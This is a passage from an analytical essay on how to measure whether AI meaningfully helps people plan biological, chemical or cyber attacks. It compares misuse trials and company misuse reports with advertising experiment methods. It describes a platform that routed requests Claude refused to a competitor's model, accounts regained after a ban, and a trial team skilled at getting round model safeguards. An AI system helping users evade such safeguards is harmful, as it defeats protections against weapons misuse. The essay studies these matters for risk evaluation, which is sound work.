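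Experts who judge how much AI helps other people also have to imagine how those people would do without it. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years. This is evidence of how widespread the concern is, but it doesn't separate the present from the near future or measure how large the increase would be.

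### What company misuse reports can show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection; up to 35 for the model's capacity to enable the harm and how the user accessed the model; and up to 30 for actual or possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second.

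Guru and colleagues think this suggests AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations more easily. That may be true, but the score could also rise because the attackers were more skilled or determined, since it doesn't compare what they did with what they would have done without AI. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which may have favoured heavy users.

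Their data are better evidence of what attackers want from AI. Attackers used 69% of the 832 accounts to seek help developing tools, mostly malware, but only 6.5% to move between machines inside a network they had broken into. A trial designer could use these figures to choose realistic tasks.

The data can't show whether skilled or struggling people rely on AI more, because everyone in the sample used Claude, Anthropic's model. Claude also graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and someone who gets good help from AI may look more skilled than they are. The weak correlation between skill and the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28) therefore doesn't establish that AI helps unskilled attackers nearly as much as skilled ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) warns that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind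 it. An analyst who adjusted for this kind of skill rating could remove part of the effect they were trying to measure.

The September report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, which Anthropic chose because they were notable or new rather than typical. Five of the cases involve scientists whose biological research could also support weapons development. Anthropic banned their accounts but does not claim that they intended harm.

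In one case, an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days, and the research continued.

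This is unusually good evidence about what people do when a company withholds its model. These scientists had another chatbot, so uplift measured against the internet alone would overstate what blocking Claude achieved. How much they lost depends on how good the other model's answers were.

Another scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited and mainly clerical. That is plausible, but it is an expert judgement based on the conversations, and Anthropic has an interest in finding that its filters worked. In a third case, a scientist used the newer Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. That shows how fast the model can work,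 but not how long the scientist would have taken without it or whether the result would have been worse.

A case involving conventional weapons came closer to a measurable outcome. A group in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software, then test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. To estimate uplift, one would also need to know whether the group could have found engineers to do the work.

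Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search helps show how unusual the five cases were, although it covers only one kind of user on one company's platform. Anthropic treats the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls to do work with possible military uses, not as evidence of an imminent biological threat aided by Claude.

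### Combining trials with other evidence

Chou and colleagues argue that researchers should validate each kind of evidence for the decision it is meant to inform. In their "evidence ladder" for testing products, cheap offline tests screen ideas, experiments on users assess the promising ones, and long-running holdouts measure lasting effects. They don't discuss misuse, but applying the ladder to it would mean running benchmarks on every model and saving trials for models that score above some threshold.

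The screening would need checking too. Chou and colleagues recommend testing a random sample of the ideas that a screen rejects. Misuse researchers could run an occasional trial on a model that the benchmarks had cleared. If participants did much better with the model than without it, the benchmarks would be failing to detect some of the help it gives. The VCT would make a poor screen for the leading models, because they would all score above a threshold set at the level of human experts.

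Researchers can also use a trial to correct a quick but less accurate measure. In *prediction-powered inference*, a model scores every case, and researchers measure the true outcome for a smaller sample and use the differences to correct the overall average. Suppose a trial produces 1,000 written plans with AI and 1,000 without, and an automatic grader gives them average marks of 60 and 50. Experts then mark a random 50 plans from each group and find that the grader was 8 points too generous to the plans written with AI and 2 points too generous to the others. The corrected averages are 52 and 48, so the gain is 4 points instead of 10. With only 50 expert marks per group, that estimate would still be uncertain. The comparison still relies on random assignment, because the experts' marks correct only the measurement.

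A *surrogate index* combines a trial with observational data to estimate an effect on an outcome that the trial is too short to observe. Let S be a short-term result, such as the quality of a plan, and let h(S) be the average long-term success rate among people with that result in past records. The estimated effect is

average of h(S) with AI − average of h(S) without AI.

Suppose past records show that 20% of projects with good plans succeed, compared with 5% of projects with poor plans. In a trial, 60% of people with AI write good plans, and 30% of people without it do. The predicted success rates are 14% and 9.5%, an uplift of 4.5 points. This assumes that AI affects success only through the quality of the plan, and that a good plan written with AI is as likely to succeed as the good plans in the records. If people understand AI's plans less well than their own, and only 10% of those who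 write good plans with AI succeed, the true success rate with AI is 8%, so AI has reduced success by 1.5 points.

Chou and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether simulated evidence can replace experiments on real users. They think the case for simulated evidence is strongest when real data are scarce, or slow or risky to collect, which is true of data on misuse. But they warn that mistakes can be especially damaging under the same conditions.

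Firms can also use "shadow" logging, which records what an alternative system would have done without showing the result to users. Chou and colleagues say this method is widely used in advertising measurement. An AI company can run a new model on the same requests as the current one and show people only the current model's answers. It could do this with requests from accounts under investigation, and experts could compare the answers without releasing the more dangerous ones. The comparison would use offenders' own questions, which benchmarks and volunteer trials lack. But it would work best for a single answer, because a person who received a different reply would have asked different questions next. The company also still wouldn't know what the person would have done with the advice.

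## The case for studying how AI helps instead of testing for an average effect

Researchers can find out what people do with a chatbot's advice by watching them work. Romero-Severson and colleagues did this in a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, they prefer description to hypothesis tests because of this pilot, and they recommend recording where people get stuck and what mistakes they make.

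### Ten people at Los Alamos

The ten participants worked at Los Alamos and had never done practical biology. Five, chosen at random, had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five had only the internet. Everyone attempted the same harmless three-day procedure, which involved getting bacteria to make a particular protein, and could try again if they failed.

| Los Alamos pilot | Internet only (5 people) | ChatGPT and internet (5 people) |
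|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 | 3 |

In the last row, three people in the ChatGPT group made the protein, compared with two in the other group. If ChatGPT had made no difference, a random split would still have put at least three of those five people in the ChatGPT group half the time. The pilot's results are consistent with ChatGPT helping a lot, not helping, or making people somewhat less successful. Romero-Severson and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with uplift.

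Staff also helped people who were stuck, for instance by suggesting how to word another prompt, so that everyone got as far as possible. That was useful for finding obstacles but bad for measuring uplift, because the control group could get expert help, the kind AI is supposed to replace.

The observations were more informative. Five of the six failures on the first attempt happened on the second day, which was evidently the hard part. In earlier practice runs, volunteers had used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. They found it distracting, and it confidently instructed them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to solve this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment, an idea no one would have gotten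 from an average effect. This safeguard would also inconvenience many honest users.

A researcher doesn't need a control group to find that an AI told someone to press a red button the machine doesn't have. But to know whether that instruction made the person's experiment fail, the researcher has to know how the person would have done with a manual or a video instead.

### Reasons for giving up hypothesis tests

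Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation for a formal test to work, that success is hard to measure, and that most laboratory studies will be too small. They also think regulators don't currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs a single answer.

Some of these reasons are weaker than others. Differences between people are a reason to run a larger trial, since random assignment balances them on average. A badly measured outcome is as much of a problem for a descriptive study as for a test. AI companies do face yes-or-no decisions, because they must decide whether to release each model and with what safeguards. They typically have days or a few weeks to decide, according to a researcher who worked on a much larger laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models.

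The point about small studies is stronger. A test on ten people will usually come out as "not significant", which readers easily mistake for "no effect". But researchers can still compare the groups without a significance test, by reporting the difference between them and the range of effects that would fit the data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by Gipiškis and colleagues, also favours estimates over yes-or-no verdicts, although it sets a strict threshold (p below 0.005) for new causal claims. The remaining disagreement is mainly about what a study can show without a sound comparison. According to the guidelines, such a study can describe what happened but can't support a claim about what AI caused.

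Romero-Severson and colleagues rely on a comparison too. They consider a task good only if almost nobody in the control group can finish it, since otherwise there is no room for uplift to appear. As a rule of thumb for study size, they suggest that if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, about 100 people should be given AI, to catch uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including even one such case, and the observers couldn't tell it from a success that would have happened without AI.

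### Where 77 people failed

The best example so far of what close study can add is a trial that found no significant effect. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet with or without large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT. In one task, cloning, participants had to join pieces of DNA. In the AI group, 16% succeeded, compared with 18% in the internet-only group, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

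One explanation is that novices lacked *tacit knowledge*, skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. If so, better chatbots might not help much. Another explanation is that the 2025 models gave bad advice, in which case better chatbots might help a lot. The two success rates fit either explanation.

The trial's records seemed to support the first. Of the 77 people with AI access, 60 requested materials for the task, and by Hong and colleagues' count, 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so most of the failures appeared to happen during the lab work.

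In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They found that many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. The researchers recounted based on what each person used in their final attempt.

| People with AI access | Original coding | Reanalysis |
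|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right components | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | not counted separately | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Apparent success rate at the hands-on step | 21% (12 of 56) | 41% (12 of 29) |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, the original coding counted only 4 as having gone wrong before the hands-on step, while the reanalysis counted 31. Rodriguez and colleagues had expected AI to be especially useful for choosing the components and the method, which requires no manual skill, but in the transcripts the models often gave incorrect advice about these choices. Hong and colleagues had also noticed such errors, but their coding hid how many people might have failed because of them.

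This improves our understanding, and a larger trial with the same coding would have missed it. Transcripts can also help show whether a poor result came from a weak model or a poorly written prompt. According to the METR piece, a trial measures the model's ability and the participants' ability to use it together. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed much worse on poorly written prompts than 2026 models do, and that the newer models avoid several of the consequential mistakes. They conclude that future trials could find more uplift.

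The recount also has weaknesses. Someone who used the right components, botched the experiment and then switched to the wrong ones would count as having chosen wrongly. SecureBio had also taken a position on the wider question nine days earlier, when *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and colleagues, argued that novices can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks, while expert judgement takes years. Mak is an author of both pieces. The counts don't depend on that view, but inferences from them about what future models will do deserve more caution.

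### Selecting people after random assignment

Rodriguez and colleagues say that novices' success rate "could be as high as" 41% if AI gave them the right advice, not that it would be. They acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway.

Random assignment made the 77 people with AI comparable to the 76 without it, but it did not do this for the 29, who got into their group by making good choices during the trial. People who choose well may also be more careful with their hands. Statisticians call analyzing a group chosen this way *conditioning on a post-treatment variable*, and it can bring back the selection bias that the trial removed.

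Comparing the 29 with the people in the internet group who had also chosen correctly wouldn't solve the problem. Let S(1) be 1 if a person would choose correctly with AI, and S(0) be 1 if the same person would choose correctly without it. The comparison would be

E[Y(1) | S(1) = 1] − E[Y(0) | S(0) = 1].

The two averages come from different kinds of people whenever AI changes who chooses correctly. In the invented example below, each group has 40 skilled people and 60 unskilled people. Skilled people succeed at the hands-on step half the time, and unskilled people succeed a tenth of the time. AI helps everyone choose correctly and has no effect on the hands-on step.

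| Invented example, 100 people per group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people who choose correctly | 30 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Unskilled people who choose correctly | 10 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Successes | 16 | 26 |
| Success rate among those who chose correctly | 40% | 26% |
| Success rate among everyone assigned | 16% | 26% |

AI made nobody worse at the hands-on step and produced ten more successes, but it seems to make people worse if we look only at those who reached that step. The last row gives the right answer because it counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to.

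The same uncertainty affects any forecast made from the cloning counts. Suppose a 2026 model had corrected all 31 people who went wrong before starting lab work. If 41% of them had then succeeded, the total would have risen from 12 to about 25 of 77, or 32%. If they had been clumsier in the lab and only 10% had succeeded, the total would have been 15 of 77, or 19%, about the same as the internet group without any AI. We can't tell from the transcripts which estimate is closer to the truth.

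Hong and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem when they reported separate results for people who had attended nearly every session. In a task that involved growing cells, the AI group led by 14 percentage points among everyone assigned and by 17 points among regular attenders, and only the 17-point lead was statistically significant. The groups lost similar numbers of people, 13 with AI and 12 without, which is reassuring, but they may have lost different kinds of people. Hong and colleagues also found that heavier users of AI were not clearly more successful at this task, but comparisons of heavy and light users are weak evidence about whether AI helps.

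Splitting the procedure into independent segments, so that people who fail one can still attempt the next, would help here. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend this for other reasons. In the cloning task, staff could have recorded each person's choices and then given everyone the right components and method before the hands-on step. Every participant would have reached that step, and the two groups would still have been comparable. Any difference between them could include the effect of what AI had taught people earlier, but it wouldn't depend on who had chosen well. To isolate AI's help with the hands-on step, researchers could randomly assign access to AI again just before it.

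### Predicting what the next model will do

Advertising gives this descriptive work some support, because knowing who responds to an ad, and at which step, helps a firm predict the results of its next campaign. For example, eBay found that search ads influenced new and occasional buyers but not frequent ones. This finding was causal because eBay grouped customers by what they had bought before the experiment. Misuse researchers can likewise group participants by anything recorded before assignment, such as laboratory experience. They can also compare the share of everyone assigned to each group who reach each step. When Active Site did this for cloning, the AI group was ahead at every step except the last.

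Behaviour after assignment can help predict an effect, even though it can't measure the effect by itself. Gordon and colleagues used last-click sales this way in their model of ad trials. Transcripts might similarly help predict uplift, but this is an inference from advertising and nobody has yet shown that it works.

MATS's *Active Site*, a project listing from a research training programme, proposes something close to this. The researchers would use chat logs and notebooks from a 2026 study of novices, together with earlier data, to predict how participants would have done with a different AI model. They would then check the predictions against real results they had held back. Predicting the effect of a new model may be hard, because a study with hundreds of participants still covers only a few models.

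Randomly assigning people to older or newer models is a more direct way to test whether newer models help more. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours making a piece of AI training software run faster, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A laboratory trial could compare 2025 and 2026 models in the same way to test the prediction that Rodriguez and colleagues drew from the transcripts. But both groups in METR's pilot had AI, so the result doesn't show how much either model helps compared with having no AI.

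## What should the control group be allowed to use?

METR's pilot illustrates that what we can learn from a trial depends on what the control group uses. Advertisers have worked on this problem longer than AI researchers and have three main ways of building a holdout.

### How advertisers build a holdout

Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016), in *Ghost Ads*, explain the methods with an imaginary campaign for the luxury shoe brand Christian Louboutin. In the simplest method, called the intention-to-treat comparison, the ad platform splits its users at random, lets only one group see the shoe ad, and compares what everyone in the two groups buys. This removes selection bias, and its only cost to the advertiser is the sales it might have made to the other group. But many people in the treatment group never see the ad, because they visit other websites or another advertiser outbids Louboutin.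 Their purchases vary for unrelated reasons, which makes the effect of the ad harder to detect.

Suppose a share p of the treatment group sees the ad, and the ad raises those people's average spending by d. The difference between the two whole groups is p × d. If the platform could pick out the people in the control group who would have seen the ad, it could compare them with the people who did see it, and the difference would be d. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. So if spending is equally variable among people who see the ad and people who don't, the whole-group comparison needs 1/p times as many people to detect the effect as reliably. Johnson and colleagues note that p can be 3% or less, and at 3% the trial has to be 33 times as large.

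Facebook reduces this problem by leaving out anyone for whom the ad never entered an auction. Gordon and colleagues explain that Facebook also bears the cost of the holdout, which is the difference between the winner's price and the runner-up's. That difference is usually small because many advertisers compete for each space.

An advertiser can also show the control group a *placebo*, usually a charity's ad. For example, the control group might see an ad about rescuing sea turtles wherever it would otherwise have seen the shoe ad. The analyst can then compare people who saw the shoe ad with people who saw the turtle ad, and ignore everyone else. The analyst can also ignore anything people bought before they saw their first ad, because the ad can't have caused it. Johnson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which placebo ads made the estimate 31% more precise, which was as good as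 adding 110% more people.

According to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019), the advertiser sometimes has to pay for the placebo ads. Johnson and colleagues worked with an online sports retailer that kept 30% of users in its control group. Placebo ads would have raised the cost of that experiment by 43%.

A more serious problem is that many ad platforms learn who responds to each ad, then show the shoe ad to people who click on shoes and the turtle ad to people who click on turtles. The two audiences then differ, which brings back the selection bias that random assignment had removed. The placebo also sets the wrong baseline. If Louboutin stopped advertising, its customers would see other companies' ads instead, including those of rival shoemakers. Part of an ad's value may be that it keeps rivals off the page, and a comparison with a sea turtle ad leaves that out.

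*Ghost ads* avoid both problems. When someone in the control group opens a page, the platform runs its usual auction without the shoe ad and shows whichever ad wins. It also simulates an auction that includes the shoe ad. If the shoe ad wins the simulation, the platform records a ghost ad for that person. The analyst then compares people who saw the shoe ad with people who have a ghost ad on record.

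A website can reject an ad that has won the auction, and the platform can't tell whether the website would have rejected an ad it never received. Google therefore simulates the auction for both groups and compares the people predicted to see the ad in each. It divides the difference by the share of those people in the treatment group who saw the ad, which was 99.9% in the sports retailer's experiment. The ads raised sales by 10.8%, even though the retailer was showing them to people who had recently looked at its products and might well have bought them anyway. Comparing the groups as assigned would have required roughly 6 to 16 times as many users for the same precision. The method avoids the cost of placebo ads, but Google spent three years building the system.

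Even ghost ads match the two groups only up to the first ad. Someone who sees the ad may visit the shop, which leads the platform to show them more ads. People in the control group can't react to an ad they never saw, so the two groups' records diverge from then on. The platform can tell which of them would have seen the ad, but not which would have clicked on it.

### Why a chatbot has no placebo

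Like advertisers, researchers running a misuse trial can compare the groups as assigned, which requires no placebo. A placebo chatbot would have to seem helpful without helping, and most people would notice within minutes that it wasn't helping.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. They said that researchers often can't hide from participants whether they have been given AI. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from what participants expect of AI instead of from its answers. Whether that is an error depends on the question. If an attacker persists for longer because they trust the chatbot, the chatbot has made the attack more likely, even if its advice is no better than a search engine's. But someone measuring the quality of the model's advice would want to exclude this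 effect.

Researchers can at least hide other information. In Amazon's study of attack planning, Gupta and colleagues called the model "FarSite" so that participants knew they had a model but not which one. Staff also removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" from the plans so that the experts marking them couldn't tell which group had written them.

Ghost ads have no close equivalent either. An ad platform can simulate its auction because it decides who sees the ad, whereas people decide for themselves whether to open a chatbot. Researchers can tell from a usage log who in the treatment group used the chatbot, but not who in the control group would have used it, just as Google can't tell who would have clicked on an ad they never saw.

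Researchers could partly replicate ghost ads by giving the control group a button that requests AI help, recording who presses it, and refusing the request. This would identify people who wanted AI at least once, but it might also annoy them or lead them to use another chatbot. The benefit would usually be small. If 90% of the treatment group use the model, comparing the groups as assigned takes only about 11% more people than an ideal comparison. Ghost ads justify so much engineering because an ad may reach only 3% of the people who could have seen it.

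### When the control group uses AI anyway

Contamination is a bigger worry than unused access. If use of AI is all or nothing, and assignment affects results only through use, then

measured effect = (share using AI in the treatment group − share using AI in the control group) × average effect on people whose use changes.

Suppose 90% of the treatment group and 30% of the control group use AI, and AI raises the success rate of the people whose use changes by 20 percentage points. The trial will show (0.9 − 0.3) × 20 = 12 points. This is because 30% of people would use AI in either group and 10% would use it in neither, so assignment makes no difference to them. Only the other 60% gain anything from being in the treatment group. (The formula also assumes that nobody uses AI only when told not to.)

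Researchers who know both shares can divide 12 by 0.6 and get back to 20 points. If they detect only a third of the cheating, they will think 10% of the control group used AI, divide 12 by 0.8 and report 15 points.

Researchers might instead want to remove the cheaters from the control group. The table gives invented success rates for the three kinds of people in the example, assuming that AI adds 20 percentage points for everyone who uses it.

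| Invented example, 100 people per group | Successes if they use AI | Successes if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 30 who would find AI in either group | 12 | 6 |
| 60 who use AI only if the trial provides it | 18 | 6 |
| 10 who never use it | – | 1 |

The treatment group has 12 + 18 + 1 = 31 successes. The control group has 12 + 6 + 1 = 19, because 30 of its members cheated, and the difference is the 12 points given by the formula. If nobody had cheated, the control group would have had 13 successes and the difference would have been 18 points. Removing the 30 cheaters leaves 7 successes among 70 people, or 10%, and the difference becomes 21 points. That is too high because removing the cheaters reintroduces selection bias. They were better at the task than the rest of the control group, and people like them are still in the treatment group.

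Even the correct estimate of 20 points applies only to the 60 people whose use of AI changed. The trial can't measure how much AI helped the 30 who would have found it anyway, because they had it in both groups. This matters for misuse because a determined attacker is probably more like someone who gets hold of a forbidden chatbot than someone who obeys the rules.

Advertising experiments also have trouble keeping their groups separate. Google's ghost ads relied on cookies, the small files that identify a web browser. People who deleted their cookies could end up in the other group, which made the ads look less effective than they were. Facebook largely avoids this because people log in with the same account on every device. A misuse trial has no equivalent safeguard, since a participant can open a competing chatbot on their own phone.

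One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues to expect much more cheating in uplift studies than in drug trials, because people in a drug trial's control group probably can't get the drug. AI can also reach the control group indirectly, when participants who know one another share what a chatbot told them. The practitioners suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites, watching how the control group uses its tools, and scheduling the two groups at different times.

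Some also proposed an amnesty after the study, in which participants could admit to using AI without penalty and researchers could exclude their data. The amnesty seems a good idea, but excluding the data doesn't, for the reason in the example above. Researchers would do better to keep everyone in the comparison and use the admissions to estimate the share who used AI.

Prizes for good results make participants try harder, as a real attacker would, but they also give the control group more reason to cheat. Paskov and colleagues point out that a realistic study lasting weeks is more likely to leak than a short one in a supervised room. The interviews are evidence of what can go wrong, but they don't establish how often it does, and only one of the 16 practitioners worked at an AI company.

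### Choosing the baseline

AI use in the control group is contamination only if the researchers want to compare AI with no AI. If they want to know what a new model adds to the models people already have, the control group should use those models. In the invented example below, 30% of people succeed with a company's new model, and how much the model seems to add depends on what the control group uses.

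| Control group uses | Success rate | Gain from the new model | Risk ratio | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No internet and no AI | 2% | 28 points | 15 | How much can the model teach someone with no other source? |
| Internet without AI | 10% | 20 points | 3 | How much more can people do than before chatbots existed? |
| The company's previous model | 26% | 4 points | 1.15 | How much more dangerous is this version than the last? |
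| The best models already public | 28% | 2 points | 1.07 | What would releasing this model add today? |

A company could truthfully report that its model multiplies success by 15 or by 1.07, depending on what the control group was allowed to use, so an uplift figure means little without its baseline. The practitioners described control groups with basic internet search, other software, and access to human experts. One pointed out that programmers had code autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so the gain from an assistant always depends on what it is compared with.

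Anthropic has used the internet as its baseline because it wanted to compare AI with "the most easily accessible alternative". That was sensible when few people had a chatbot. Free chatbots are now about as easy to reach as a search engine, so the baseline should probably include them. Facebook's holdout follows the same principle by showing people the ad that came second in the auction instead of a blank space.

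But a baseline that moves with the technology can hide a large cumulative rise, which one practitioner called the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose a company releases five models, and each raises the success rate by 4 points, taking it from 10% to 30% overall. If the company compares each model only with the one before, it sees only a 4-point gain each time and may decide each time that the risk is acceptable.

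Comparing each model with its competitors can also miss what the models add together. Suppose two companies are about to release equally good models, and either would raise the success rate from 10% to 30%. Each company can say that its own model adds nothing, because people could use the other one. Both are right, but the two releases together add 20 percentage points. A comparison with public models therefore suits a company deciding alone whether to withhold its model, but a government that could restrict both companies also needs to know the combined effect.

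Running two control groups, one with the internet alone and one with today's public models, would answer both questions. If all groups are the same size, this requires 50% more participants than a study with one control group. Paskov and colleagues don't propose this design, but they report calls for researchers to state which tool the AI replaces and, where possible, to use standard sets of control tools.

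But keeping a baseline fixed is difficult. Search engines now have AI built in, so researchers have to create an AI-free internet artificially, and fewer people outside the trial use anything like it. Older models also change. One practitioner found that a model with the same name had begun refusing more requests after an update, and that researchers could no longer get the earlier version. People also get better at using chatbots, so if a second trial finds more uplift six months after the first, some of the increase may come from practice rather than a better model.

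### Four trials of attack planning

RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have each tested whether AI helps people write plans for attacks with biological or other weapons. All four let their control groups use the internet but not AI.

In the RAND report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) studied language models from the summer of 2023. Their main result comes from 12 of the 15 teams they formed, and each of those 12 had three researchers with relevant experience. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks, and experts in biology and security scored their plans from 1 to 9. Plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64).

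One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. They had access to AI but got little use out of it, so the trial may have measured that model's refusals more than its knowledge. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time. Four control teams are too few to support that conclusion, although it also fits what the teams said about the models.

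The other three teams lacked experience in biology, and all of them had a model. No similar team worked with the internet alone, so we can't measure how much AI helped them. One of these three teams, whose members were skilled at getting round a model's safeguards, wrote the highest-scoring plan of all 15. Judging by the chat logs, the team seems to have owed its biology score mainly to careful reading of published research rather than to the AI. The plan also didn't go through the formal discussion among experts that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

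OpenAI ran a larger trial with GPT-4. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI study reveals surprising role of AI in future biological threat creation*. OpenAI randomly assigned people within each group to use the internet with or without GPT-4. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. Like RAND's trial, this one is now mainly of historical interest, because newer models are far more capable.

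Anthropic's 2025 trial found a much larger difference. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 contractors who had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The AI groups used Claude with its safeguards removed, so refusals could not hide how much the model could help, as they may have at RAND. The accounting firm Deloitte marked the plans. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

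An online summary of Anthropic's results, *Claude 4*, gives the average scores as 25% for the control group and 63% for the Opus 4 group, each plus or minus 13 points. Anthropic had set the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times the control group's score, and it judged the actual ratio, 2.53, to be "sufficiently close" to that limit to matter. If the control group had averaged 22%, the ratio would have been 2.86, over the limit, even though the Opus 4 group had done nothing differently. A three-point difference is well within the uncertainty for a group of ten people or fewer, so Anthropic was right not to treat a result just under the limit as reassuring.

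The choice of baseline matters at least as much. If both ratios come from the same control group, people with Opus 4 scored about 1.5 times as high as people with Sonnet 4 (2.53 divided by 1.70). A company that used Sonnet 4 as its baseline and kept the limit of 2.8 would have found that Opus 4 fell well below it.

### Amazon's three groups

Gupta and colleagues ran the largest of the four trials, with 527 non-experts and separate exercises for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each exercise had three groups:

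- **Search only:** people spent one day writing a plan with a search engine.
- **Search, then model:** people did the same on the first day, then returned on a second day to revise their plans with the model.
- **Model from the start:** people spent one day writing a plan with the model.

The control group for new plans included the first-day work of the people who later returned, which roughly doubled the group's size. The figure for revised plans also includes the benefit of another day's work. Inviting the search-only group back for a second day with the search engine would have controlled for that extra day.

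Measuring the making and revising of plans separately still seems worthwhile. In at least one of the four fields, the model's apparent effects on the two tasks were both statistically significant but in opposite directions. A trial that tested only the making of new plans might miss help that matters to someone who already has a plan.

Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only for radiological weapons. Their rule required a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for making plans and for revising them. But in discussing the radiological results, they report significant uplift only for making plans, so it isn't clear that the finding met the rule. Amazon still treated it as a warning. It gave the model more safety training, updated its content filters and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the limits.

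The finding also depends on what Amazon compared the model with. The control group had only a traditional search engine, although the public could already use other chatbots. The results therefore don't measure what the model's release would have added for someone who already had a chatbot, only how the model compared with searching the web. Meta's safety framework, as Gupta and colleagues quote it, sets the baseline at "textbooks, internet, existing AI". The same model could therefore show material uplift by Amazon's method and none by Meta's.

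## Which outcome counts? Clicks and sales, test answers and laboratory work

In all four trials of attack planning, the outcome was the mark experts gave to written plans. A good plan is dangerous only if it makes an attack more likely to succeed. Advertisers know from experience that an early sign of success can improve while the result they care about stays the same.

### When clicks rise and sales don't

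Suppose an advertiser shows each of three versions of a shoe ad to 10,000 randomly chosen people.

| Invented example, 10,000 people per ad | Clicks | Bought after clicking | Bought in a shop without clicking | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ad | 200 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Ad with a prize draw | 600 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Ad with the nearest shop's address | 100 | 10 | 35 | 45 |

The prize draw triples the clicks but adds no sales, because the extra people who click want the prize. The shop's address halves the clicks but raises sales by half, because it sends people to the shop. An advertiser who counted only clicks would choose the ad with the prize draw and drop the one with the address, which sells the most.

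Real ads also tend to move the early measures more, as the median lifts in the 663 Facebook trials showed.

Let S be the proxy, here a click, and Y the final outcome, here a sale. S can stand in for Y only if

Pr(Y = 1 | S, with the treatment) = Pr(Y = 1 | S, without the treatment)

for every value of S. This is the assumption behind the surrogate index: the treatment affects the final outcome only through the proxy, and a given result on the proxy predicts the final outcome equally well in both groups. The ad with the shop's address fails because it produces sales without clicks. The prize draw fails because only 3.3% of the people who click on it buy shoes, compared with 10% for the plain ad.

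In a misuse study, S might be a score on a biology test and Y success in the laboratory. A chatbot could weaken the link between them by giving people correct answers they don't understand well enough to use. It could also help in ways a test doesn't measure, such as by persuading someone not to give up. A test score could therefore overstate or understate the help a person gets. Researchers have to measure something closer to the final outcome to find out which. In 2026, one group published a study of novices answering questions at a computer, and another a trial of novices working in a laboratory.

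### Novices at a computer

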